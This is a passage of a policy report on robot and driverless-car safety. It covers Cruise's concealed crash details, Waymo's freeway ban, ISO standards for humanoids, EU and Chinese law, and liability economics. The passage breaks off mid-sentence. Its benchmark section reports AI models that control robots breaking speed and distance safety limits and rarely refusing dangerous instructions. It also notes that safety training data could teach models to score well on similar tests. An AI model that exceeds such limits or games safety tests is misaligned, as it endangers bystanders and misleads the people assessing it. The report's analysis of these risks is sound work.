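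Cruise's fines were small compared with its losses. It paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 in the criminal case and, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. These fines total about $2.1 million, while Cruise had over $10 billion in operating losses since 2016, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. Losing the permit did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer run driverless taxis in its home city.

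GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand, as well as growing competition (GM, 2024). Cruise had lost more than $20 for every dollar of revenue, so GM might eventually have closed it even without the accident, but the accident made it much harder to argue for waiting.

### Permits in stages, and reports after crashes

California law requires staged deployment. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to the DMV for a deployment permit. Under rules adopted in April 2026, it must drive 50,000 test miles at each stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, as Fredly reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The rules also include a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough, according to the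 law firm Covington (2026).

The mileage requirement is weak evidence by itself. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would only rule out rates above 60 per million miles, while human drivers in big cities have a few per million. The requirement therefore screens out only very dangerous cars, and most of the evidence of safety has to come from the safety case.

Taxi companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which runs separate pilot and deployment programs and lets companies charge fares only in the deployment program. The CPUC requires the matching DMV permit first.

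After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked the federal government to review test vehicles before they went on public roads, according to ETSC's *"Inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019). In 2021, NHTSA instead introduced a Standing General Order that required companies to report certain crashes within one day of learning about them, according to American Association for Justice's *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (2024). The reports had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. NHTSA extended the deadline to five days in 2025.

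The order relies on companies to report honestly. NHTSA learned what Cruise had left out only by watching a video it had requested. The order also requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from those reports alone. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise did require that company to report its mileage and the number of cars it was running.

### Waymo and Tesla

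Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has expanded city by city. It runs closed-course trials and then phased tests on public roads before opening a service (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). By May 2026 it covered 1,400 square miles in 11 cities with about 3,000 vehicles, and it was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of the year (Electrek, 2026). On August 14 the California Public Utilities Commission cleared it to charge for driverless rides in 18 counties. By November it was operating in 15 metropolitan areas with 4,488 vehicles.

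Tesla's "Robotaxi" service in the San Francisco Bay Area has a person in the driver's seat and operates under a charter carrier's permit, the kind a limousine company gets. When Tesla applied for the permit, the Los Angeles Times (2025) explained that it is only a prerequisite for the California Public Utilities Commission's driverless program. A commission official said in March 2026 that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service". In Austin, Texas, where the rules are looser, Tesla started with an employee in the passenger seat in June 2025 and began removing that employee from some cars in January 2026.

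Tesla is in one sense the more cautious company in California because someone in the car can take over, though Uber also had someone who could take over in Tempe. The bigger difference is that the public can find out less about Tesla. Waymo has to file quarterly safety data with the CPUC, and Tesla doesn't. Tesla opposed extending the requirement to services like its own, calling it "burdensome", according to Electrek, which is openly critical of the company. A company can therefore avoid much of the scrutiny by keeping a human in the car, whether or not that human makes the ride safer.

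### Waymo's 82%

In more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The figure comes from Waymo's own analysis, which Fortune covered in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA, including crashes that someone else caused. To calculate the crash rate for human drivers, its published method takes the number of crashes in police records from the same cities and divides it by estimates of how many miles people drive there. Because busy downtown streets have more crashes per mile, the method gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's taxis drive most.

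It also raises the count of injury crashes by human drivers, on the assumption that 32% of them are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the 82% would fall to about 74%, which is still a large difference.

Other objections are harder to answer with arithmetic. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober person in a new car would be a tougher comparison. Deaths are too rare to compare well. At the US rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have only about three in 270 million miles. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the miles came from ordinary streets.

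A crash statistic also leaves out dangerous behavior that happens not to hurt anyone. That is what got Waymo into trouble in November.

### The freeway ban

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", and announced the ban six days later. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the ban covers both driverless testing and the taxi service.

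Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five service areas where they had been available (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Two recalls followed, each apparently covering all 4,488 vehicles. For the first, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. For now, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways. The second recall concerns cars that didn't stay stopped when police signaled by hand. Waymo was still working on a fix at the end of November.

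This case supports using permits that specify a setting. Before anyone was hurt, the DMV barred Waymo's taxis from freeways, where the problem was, but let them keep operating on city streets, where the safety record is strong.

The weak point was Waymo's return to freeways after an earlier fix. In June, Waymo recalled thousands of cars for driving past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November, its California freeway rides were halted for the second time in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Whatever evidence persuaded Waymo that the first fix worked wasn't good enough. Waymo was giving a little over half a million rides a week in November, according to Fortune. That was far short of its target, but there is no sign that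 the target led it to hurry back to freeways.

### Did one company's accident slow the others?

Herzberg's death hardly slowed Uber's competitors in the United States. Arizona's governor suspended only Uber's testing, though Toyota paused its own road tests for a while. Surveys by the motoring organization AAA found that the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% the following spring. Waymo still opened a commercial taxi service in the Phoenix suburbs less than nine months after the death.

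After the Cruise collision, San Francisco's city attorney again called on the CPUC to reverse its decision to allow unlimited expansion of driverless taxis (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The CPUC instead approved Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula in March 2024, five months after the collision. If anything, Cruise's collapse helped Waymo by removing its closest competitor.

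China reacted differently after a Xiaomi SU7 using assisted driving crashed at a construction closure on a highway in Anhui province on March 29, 2025, killing three university students. Xiaomi said the system warned of an obstacle and began slowing the car, and that the driver took over, but the car hit a concrete barrier seconds later at about 60 miles per hour.

A crash involving one company's car forced every carmaker to change its plans. In April the industry ministry called in carmakers and told them to stop advertising assisted driving as "autonomous" and not to test unfinished features on customers. It also tightened control over software updates. In September it published a draft of mandatory safety requirements for assisted driving, which it planned to apply to new models from 2027.

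The kind of product probably explains much of this contrast. California issues permits to individual companies, so it can punish one and leave the rest alone. Chinese carmakers had already sold assisted driving to huge numbers of private owners, and the ministry saw the misleading advertising as a problem across the industry. Three accidents are too few to be sure, and nobody knows which permits American officials would have granted sooner if Uber and Cruise had been more careful. But the American cases suggest that a company can't count on fear of a shared backlash to keep its rivals careful.

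### Did caution pay?

Cruise was the first company to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. It got its CPUC permit in June 2022, 14 months before Waymo got the equivalent, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. Cruise had lost this advantage by the end of 2023. Uber, which had tried to catch up by putting more test cars on the road, gave up developing its own driverless cars in 2020.

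Waymo's success is weaker evidence for caution than it looks. Waymo started earlier than the others, had better technology by 2017 and belonged to one of the richest companies in the world, so it could afford years of losses. A startup that copied its patience might have run out of money. Waymo also wasn't always last to market, since it opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The record supports the narrower conclusion that being first gave Cruise no advantage that could outlast one badly handled accident.

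Cruise might have survived the collision if it had told regulators everything that morning. The DMV might still have suspended the cars because it also considered them unsafe, but it would have had no reason to doubt what Cruise said about the repairs.

### What carries over to humanoids

Some of the engineering lessons apply directly to humanoids. Cruise's taxi hurt the pedestrian further by carrying out a safety routine, and a humanoid that cuts power to its motors can fall on the person it was trying to avoid. Makers therefore have to test safety responses as carefully as ordinary tasks. Waymo's recalls covered its whole fleet because all the cars had the same fault, and a fleet of humanoids can share a fault in the same way. The case of Uber's operator shows the risk of relying on one employee to watch a robot that usually works, since the employee can get bored.

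The statistics carry over to other robots much less well. Police record car crashes, governments estimate miles driven, and millions of human drivers provide a baseline. American employers have to report deaths and severe injuries at work, but not how many hours robots spend near people. Accidents in homes usually aren't reported at all. At an average of 20 miles per hour, Waymo's 270 million miles amount to 13.5 million hours of driving. A fleet of 2,000 humanoids working full time would need more than three years to match that, and there would still be no obvious human figure to compare its record with.

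Household humanoids would also compare less favorably with the people they replace. Human drivers are dangerous, so even an imperfect driverless car can prevent injuries. But someone folding laundry almost never seriously injures anyone, so a humanoid that took over the chore could be much safer per hour than a Waymo taxi and still make the home more dangerous.

Permits could work for humanoids, but no equivalent of the driverless permit exists for a robot in a private home. A government that wanted one could start with public places and rental fleets, where it can find the operator and inspect the machines. It would also have to decide whether the rules cover teleoperated robots. If permit and accident-reporting rules applied only to autonomous robots, a company could put a remote operator in charge, as 1X does for some of NEO's tasks, and stay outside the rules, just as Tesla does with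 a driver in the seat.

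## Safety standards that competitors write together

Because there is no permit system for humanoids, the most detailed safety rules come from technical standards, which robot makers help to write. The main publisher is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO doesn't inspect products or fine anyone, but factories write its standards into purchase contracts and insurers ask about them. After an accident, a court can also compare the maker's conduct with the standard.

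### When following a standard pays

Suppose two makers each expect to earn $10 million from a new robot. Meeting a safety standard costs $3 million, and skipping it adds $5 million in expected accident costs, so a maker without competitors would meet it. But a maker that skips the standard launches earlier and takes $4 million from a rival that complies. The table shows one maker's expected profit, in millions of dollars.

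| The maker's choice | Rival meets the standard | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the standard | 7 | 3 |
| Skips it, and buyers don't care | 9 | 5 |
| Skips it, and buyers' reaction costs $3 million | 6 | 2 |

If buyers don't care, skipping earns $2 million more whatever the rival does. Both makers therefore skip and earn 5 each, although they would earn 7 each if both complied. If skipping also costs $3 million in lost orders or higher insurance premiums, complying is the better choice in both columns. In general, a maker complies voluntarily when

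*a* + *p* > *c* + *h*,

where *a* is the accident cost it avoids, *p* the penalty from buyers and insurers, *c* the cost of complying and *h* the value of the head start. Here *p* has to exceed $2 million.

A standard makes that penalty possible, because a buyer who can't judge an emergency stop can still ask for a certificate. It also lowers *c*, since one agreed test replaces a separate argument with each customer. A car factory has safety engineers who will ask for the certificate, but a family buying a household robot probably won't. A startup that would go bankrupt after an accident is even harder to persuade. If it would pay only $1 million of the expected $5 million, the penalty has to exceed $6 million. A regulator is therefore most needed to enforce a standard for home robots and poor companies. A regulator that keeps noncompliant robots off the market also removes the head start.

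### Limits on contact

The oldest protection is a fence with a gate that stops the robot when someone opens it. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, and its companion specification, ISO/TS 15066, allow four other methods for robots that share space with workers. The robot can stop when someone enters its area, move only while a worker guides it by hand, slow down and stop as a person approaches, or limit its force so that a collision does little harm.

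ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safety sensors, gives the distance at which a robot must begin to stop:

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*.

*K* is the speed of an approaching person, set at 1.6 meters per second for someone walking. *T* is the total time the system takes to stop, and *C* is a margin for reaching past the sensor. An arm that stops in 0.3 seconds needs about half a meter of separation plus the margin.

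The force limits in ISO/TS 15066 depend on the part of the body. A robot may press on a person's chest with up to 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, and a brief blow may reach 280 newtons. The face has a limit of 65 newtons for pressing and no permitted value for a blow. The limits are meant to prevent pain, so they are well below the forces that break bones.

The specification models the chest as a spring with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per meter, so a 280-newton blow corresponds to 280²/(2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules. A 4-kilogram arm moving at 0.9 meters per second has roughly that much energy. A falling 60-kilogram humanoid has 470 joules, and even 1% of that would exceed the limit if it went into the chest of someone underneath.

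The limits are also meant for adult workers. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 doesn't apply where the public has access, according to ISO (2025). Service robots in homes and public places, where children are most likely to encounter robots, fall under ISO 13482, which has no comparable table of force limits and leaves much more to the maker's risk assessment.

### A stop button that makes the robot fall

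Conventional safety engineering assumes that a machine without power is safe. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) use the term "fail-passive gap" for the fact that this assumption fails for humanoids. They work for Siemens, which makes industrial safety equipment, and they built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1 humanoid to find out exactly where certification fails.

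The humanoid robot moved small cubes in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 meters. If someone crossed a light curtain on the open side or pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sent a wireless command to the robot, whose software then had to bring it to a balanced standstill. Engineers can calculate the reliability of everything up to that command. A comparable Siemens system for ordinary machinery has about one dangerous failure per 136 million hours, including failures of the two switches that finally cut the power. The humanoid instead relies on balancing software to stop safely. That software runs on a computer with no safety rating, and nobody has established how often it fails.

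Ding and colleagues cut the robot's communications 12 times, in four ways, and it came to a stable halt within 1.3 seconds every time. That is encouraging, but by the 3/*n* rule of thumb, 12 successes can't rule out a fall in one stop out of four. Stopping is also harder when the robot has one foot in the air, because it has to finish the step first. Braking too sharply can cause a fall too.

They put the worst-case stopping time at about 1.1 seconds, which gives a separation of 1.76 meters before adding the margin, already longer than the short side of the cell. If the wireless link takes as long as its settings permit, their listed delays add up to nearly 1.3 seconds and the distance rises to about 2 meters. A robot walking toward the person needs more distance. A humanoid that keeps such distances can work beside a conveyor but can't hand anyone a tool.

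Emergency-stop rules create another difficulty. A Category 0 stop cuts power at once, a Category 1 stop brings the robot to a controlled halt and then cuts power, and a Category 2 stop halts it but leaves the power on. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their robot's halt to Category 1. But if a robot needs power to stay standing, its halt looks more like Category 2, which the emergency-stop standard, ISO 13850, doesn't accept. A robot could sit or kneel before switching itself off, but that takes time and could trap someone. A heavy wheeled base avoids the problem, so a strict standard might push makers away from legs.

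### The draft for robots that balance

ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whatever their number of legs or wheels. According to ISO's proposal for the project, existing standards leave a gap because the one for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover factories.

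The standard will cover only workplaces that the public can't freely enter, so it won't apply to a humanoid in a shopping mall or a home kitchen. ISO notes that it also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. A remotely driven humanoid falls just as hard as an autonomous one, so remote control is a loophole here too.

| Text | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
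|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Current, revised in 2025 |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Contact between robots and workers | Published in 2016, largely absorbed into ISO 10218-2 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | 2014 edition current, new edition in final approval in September |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces | Committee draft, no publication date |
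| ISO 25785-2 | Installing balancing robots | Planned |

*Robots humanoïdes* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) reports that a guide for the French trade publication Robot Magazine found that none of five ISO texts meant for humanoid and legged robots, including the new edition of ISO 13482, had been published. Europe's new Machinery Regulation will therefore take effect in January 2027 without a harmonised standard that fully covers a walking humanoid. European bodies plan to adopt ISO 25785-1 as well, according to DIN, Germany's standards institute.

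### Who writes the rules

Work on ISO 25785-1 began in July 2025 and is scheduled to take three years, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026). Novanta, which supplies robot components, sits on the working group with manufacturers, safety engineers and other technical experts. It says members learn early where markets and regulation are heading and can help shape the standard.

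The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, set up a separate study group in 2024 to work out which standards humanoids need. Its chair, Aaron Prather, works for ASTM International, which also publishes standards. The group's report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather, Keller et al., 2025), recommends against defining "humanoid" and proposes classifying every robot by what it can do. On its example scale for mobility, a robot that stays upright when switched off is at level 1, one that must balance is at level 2, and one that steps or jumps is at level 3. This is a good idea, because a maker couldn't avoid a rule on falling by changing a robot's shape so that it no longer counts as a humanoid.

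The group considers stability the main bottleneck and wants agreed tests for it. It also warns that people expect a human-shaped robot to understand more than it does. It proposes that ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. It concludes that humanoids need an accepted safety standard before anyone deploys them around the public or untrained people, but makers have not waited for one.

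### Slow drafts and interested parties

According to ANSI (2024), Prather said when the study group started that standards bodies used to wait until a robot reached the market, but that humanoids were developing too quickly for that. Drafting has still been slow. ISO 25785-1 was a working draft in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a listing by Serbia's standards institute (ISS), and had advanced only to committee draft a year later. If the standard is published in mid-2028 and shipments stay at their third-quarter level, makers will ship more than 100,000 humanoids before then. China may move faster, since its industry ministry has proposed at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

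The standards are delayed partly because some research questions are still open. *Humanoids 2025 Workshop* (2025) lists among them how to measure stability and whether to judge humanoids against people or against other industrial robots. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, with less work on cybersecurity. A standard based on that research would prevent collisions better than it would prevent flaws like the one in Unitree's Bluetooth setup.

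Companies that can spare engineers for several days of meetings have more influence over a standard than those that can't. They also know how a falling robot behaves, so a committee without them would write worse rules. But they may choose a test their own machines already pass, or one so expensive that only large makers can afford it. Peggy Johnson, chief executive of Agility Robotics, has urged American policymakers to prefer voluntary, industry-led standards to binding regulation. Le Fil Robotique points out that Agility has a commercial interest in the outcome. Her proposal would work best for warehouse robots like Agility's, whose buyers can demand compliance, and worst for robots sold to families.

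Antitrust law restrains the most blatant abuses. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The proposal to approve it lost by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988, in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, that the steel makers had no immunity from antitrust liability. Competitors can usually agree legally on how to measure a robot's stopping distance. Agreeing on launch dates is much riskier, even for the sake of safety, because the Court held in 1978 that engineers couldn't justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition endangered the public.

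### Testing a robot's judgment

A robot that respects every force limit can still be dangerous, for example by handing a toddler a knife. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests are meant to measure whether the AI model controlling a robot would recognize such dangers. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, which tested how models judge descriptions and images of risky situations. ASIMOV-2.0 followed six months later, with tests of whether models recognize injury risks, spot hazards in video and stay within the limits of a particular robot body. Every leading model, including GPT-5, broke those limits at least 30% of the time, according to the summary in *ARC* (2026).

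Scores have since risen quickly. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, gives Google's own figures from July 2026.

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects a person within 1 meter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Google had released ER 1.6, a model built for robots, only in April. Its successor, ER 2, is much better but still far less reliable than engineers expect a safety device to be. If all of ER 2's errors on the second test were failures to detect a person, and someone came near the robot ten times per shift, it would miss someone on most days. The highest performance level in ISO 13849, a standard for safety controls, allows less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger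 and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ASIMOV-2.0, presents that kind of reliability as a goal for later systems.

A simple sensor can detect a person within a meter far more reliably than a language model can, so the model doesn't need to do that job alone. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, recommend leaving numerical limits to fixed monitors and using language models for rules that are hard to program, such as not offering a tool blade-first. They tested numerical rules first because these are easier, reasoning that a model that can't keep to a distance limit shouldn't be trusted with vaguer rules. Four models directed a simulated humanoid through 40 sessions of 100 text commands. The robot had to stay at or below 30% of full speed when a person was within 1 meter, and stop when a person was within 0.5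 meters.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the rules rarely or never, while GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in a session. These are small, older models, so the ranking is weak evidence about today's best models. A finding about memory is more likely to hold for newer models. When Bajrami and colleagues shortened the conversation history that each model received, which saves money, the three commercial models' behavioral problems fell by 42% to 57% on average. But GPT-4o-mini's rule violations nearly doubled, from 3.8 to 7.2 per session. A routine software change can therefore improve a robot's average behavior while making the robot more dangerous.

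Most tests of this kind also take place in simulated homes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews one in which even models that perceived hazards well almost never refused a dangerous instruction. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that yes-or-no questions and rule-following don't show whether a model understands a hazard. Their test has 1,632 tasks, a third of which follow a situation over time. They also prepared 40,000 examples for safety training, which could make robots safer but could also teach models to do well on similar tests.

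Google's newest test, ASIMOV-Agentic, checks whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is unsure, according to Parada. *ARC* argues that passing it wouldn't certify a whole robot or settle what that robot may do at a particular site. Google also writes and publishes the test while competing on it. A standard for learned behavior would need an outside laboratory with test scenes that developers haven't seen, and a rule on which software updates require retesting.

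## Product law, mandatory rules and liability

A technical standard restrains a robot maker only when a customer, an insurer or the law requires compliance. The law can require evidence of safety before a robot is sold, or make the maker pay for the harm after an accident.

Requiring approval before sale holds every maker to the same minimum safety standard, so none can get to market sooner by skipping a test. It also delays makers whose robots were already safe, and if only a few laboratories can run the tests, every maker has to wait for them. The standard reflects what officials knew when they wrote it, so it may be several robot models out of date.

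Liability leaves the launch date to the maker, which usually knows its own robot better than any official. A maker that expects to pay for every injury has reason to adopt any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, even if no rule requires it. But Steven Shavell, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that companies take too little care if they can't pay for the harm they cause or don't expect victims to sue. Home robots raise both problems, since a startup may have little money and a family may never learn that its robot leaked video. Shavell's main argument against relying on regulation alone also applies to humanoids, because officials know less than makers about how they fail.

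### When the damage exceeds the maker's assets

Suppose a startup has 2,000 robots in homes, and each year there is a 5% chance that a faulty software update injures several people at once, causing $100 million of harm. A backup system that costs $2 million a year would cut that chance to 1%. The backup would prevent $4 million of expected harm a year, twice what it costs, so the startup ought to install it.

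If the startup's assets are only $30 million, it can't lose more than that. The backup then saves it 4% of $30 million, or $1.2 million, which is less than the cost, so it goes without. After an accident, the victims would recover at most 30 cents on the dollar. In general, a maker installs a precaution when

Δ*p* × min(*A*, *H*) > *x*,

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of an accident, *A* the maker's assets, *H* the harm and *x* the cost of the precaution. In this example, only makers with more than $50 million would install the backup.

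Compulsory insurance makes someone with enough money bear the rest of the loss. Its effect on safety depends on how the insurer sets the premium.

| Who bears the loss | Yearly saving from the backup | Does the maker install it? |
|---|---|---|
| A company that can pay $100 million | $4 million | Yes |
| The startup, uninsured | $1.2 million | No |
| The startup, fully insured, with a premium that reflects the risk | $4 million | Yes |
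| The startup, fully insured, with the same premium for every maker | Nothing | No |

Insurance therefore guarantees compensation in both of the last two cases but improves safety in only one. With a flat premium, the startup has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because it no longer risks its own $30 million.

Insurers can set premiums by risk only if they can tell a safe robot from a dangerous one. They have no long record of humanoid accidents, but they can inspect the robots. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began insuring and inspecting boilers in 1866, and in the 1890s insurers backed the testing laboratory now called UL. An insurer of humanoids could ask for an incident log, test the emergency stop and refuse to cover robots that work unsupervised.

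The minimum cover also has to be high enough. California has required companies testing driverless cars to show that they can pay a $5 million judgment, but Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to one pedestrian dragged by its taxi. With $5 million of cover, the insurer and the startup in the example could together lose $35 million. The backup would then save them $1.4 million a year, which is still less than it costs.

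Full insurance would make some launches unprofitable. Without the backup or insurance, the startup expects to pay $1.5 million a year for accidents, or $750 per robot. With both, it pays $3 million a year, or $1,500 per robot, ignoring the insurer's overheads. If customers won't pay the difference, the startup should probably wait, because launching without the backup and insurance would leave part of the cost to the people its robots might injure.

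Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes a driverless car's insurer compensate victims directly, then lets the insurer claim against the manufacturer. A similar rule for robots would let an injured family get compensation without first having to prove a software fault.

### Europe's new laws and their dates

The European Union is bringing in several laws relevant to robots within two years. A new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, and the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, which deals with security flaws, apply from December 11, 2027.

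The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in regulated products were due to take effect in August 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to August 2, 2028, because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready. The Omnibus was published on July 24, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent duties into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same day in 2028. These will cover risk management, training data, human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

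### One humanoid's path through EU law

In a hypothetical case, an importer sells a 30-kilogram humanoid robot to a family in Lyon in March 2027. The robot was made in Shenzhen and runs an American company's AI model.

It isn't obvious which law covers a humanoid robot used in the home. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. An authority could therefore decide that a humanoid that folds laundry is an appliance and that the Regulation doesn't apply to it. Le Fil Robotique says the same robot may face different rules on a production line and in a service job, because its use matters more than its appearance.

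If the French authorities treat the robot as machinery, its maker has to assess the risks, compile a technical file and declare that the robot meets the regulation's safety requirements. Among other things, the robot has to remain stable, resist tampering and stay within its defined task and movement space. This would be a change for some companies. If Robert Gruendel is right that Figure had no formal risk assessment when he arrived, Figure could not lawfully have sold its robot in Europe at that point.

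In most cases, though, the maker checks its own work. An outside body has to examine only machines in a few listed categories, one of which is machinery whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". That clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning in the family's home, but it may not cover one that learned in the laboratory and no longer changes. A maker can avoid the question by using a simple distance sensor for the safety stop, which is probably also the safer design.

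A maker can sell a robot in the EU even if no harmonised standard exists for it. Following such a standard creates a legal presumption that the robot meets the EU law. Without one, the maker has to justify its own solution to each requirement, and an authority that doubts the solution has no agreed test to apply.

Until August 2028, the robot's AI faces few extra duties. After that, its duties depend largely on whether it counts as a safety component. Under the Omnibus, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for automation or convenience don't qualify. A model that moves the robot's arms could count as automation, even though the arms are the part most likely to hit someone. The 2024 definition also included components whose failure endangers people, so the effect of the Omnibus depends on how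 far authorities now narrow that definition.

Suppose a software update in autumn 2027 lets the robot carry hot pans with nobody watching. The Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a change the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned. A manufacturer that described the update in its original risk assessment may therefore be able to install it without a new assessment, even though the update would make the deployment much riskier in the same setting and with the same hardware.

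### After an accident in Lyon

If the robot then burns a child, the Product Liability Directive requires the parents to prove only that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, not that anyone was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, or if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court presumes a defect. It can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, provided that the parents show a defect is likely.

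The directive treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer responsible for later updates it controls. The parents can also sue the importer, so they don't have to sue in Shenzhen. If a defect in the AI model caused the accident, the model's American supplier is liable as the maker of a component. The supplier's terms of use may require the robot company to reimburse it, but they can't limit the supplier's liability to the child. This matters to companies such as Google, whose terms leave much of the responsibility for safety with the robot's builder.

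The directive still leaves some victims without compensation. Makers can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless the member state has abolished that defense. They are likely to raise it in the first cases about accidents involving learned behavior. If video of a family leaks, the family can't get compensation under the directive unless the leak causes something like a medically recognized psychological injury, although data protection law may help.

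The directive doesn't require insurance either. Member states may set up compensation schemes for cases where every liable company is bankrupt, but don't have to. The European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for robots in 2017, but the EU never adopted it.

### A deadline that rewards early sales

The Omnibus gives high-risk AI that is already on sale a grace period. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a model, it can keep selling that model under the old rules after the deadline, as long as the design stays the same. The grace period could cover the humanoid if authorities classed it as radio equipment, which remains directly under the AI Act. A maker would then have a reason to sell one robot in July 2028 that it might otherwise have kept testing until the autumn.

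A significant design change ends the grace period. This limits the loophole, since robot makers revise their software every few months, but it could discourage a maker from replacing a weak safety system. For machinery, the Commission could avoid both problems by setting a different transition period for its delegated rules.

The same law lets member states allow companies to test high-risk AI in machines under real-world conditions, if the states first adopt detailed rules with strong safeguards and notify the Commission. A maker could then, for example, collect evidence in 20 supervised homes before selling to thousands of families.

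### China's standards, voluntary and mandatory

In February 2026 a committee under China's industry ministry published a standard system for humanoids and embodied AI. It is a plan for which standards to write. Its six parts cover common foundations, brain-like and intelligent computing, limbs and components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics.

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on April 1, 2027. They are recommendations, according to RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026), and most concern performance. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that a robot should grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time and fragile or easily deformed ones at least 85% of the time. It should also update its estimate of its posture 200 times a second.

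The most direct protection for bystanders is a suggested top speed of 0.5 meters per second near people. This would help in a collision, since a 60-kilogram robot walking at that speed has only 7.5 joules of kinetic energy, but it wouldn't make a fall much gentler.

On December 2 the ministry proposed nine mandatory standards. Under Chinese law, companies may not make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard. The notice, 工业和信息化部's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), opens the plans to write these standards for comment from December 3 to 9. The full texts have not yet been published.

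The ethics standard has attracted the most attention. Xinhua lists requirements for the robot to:

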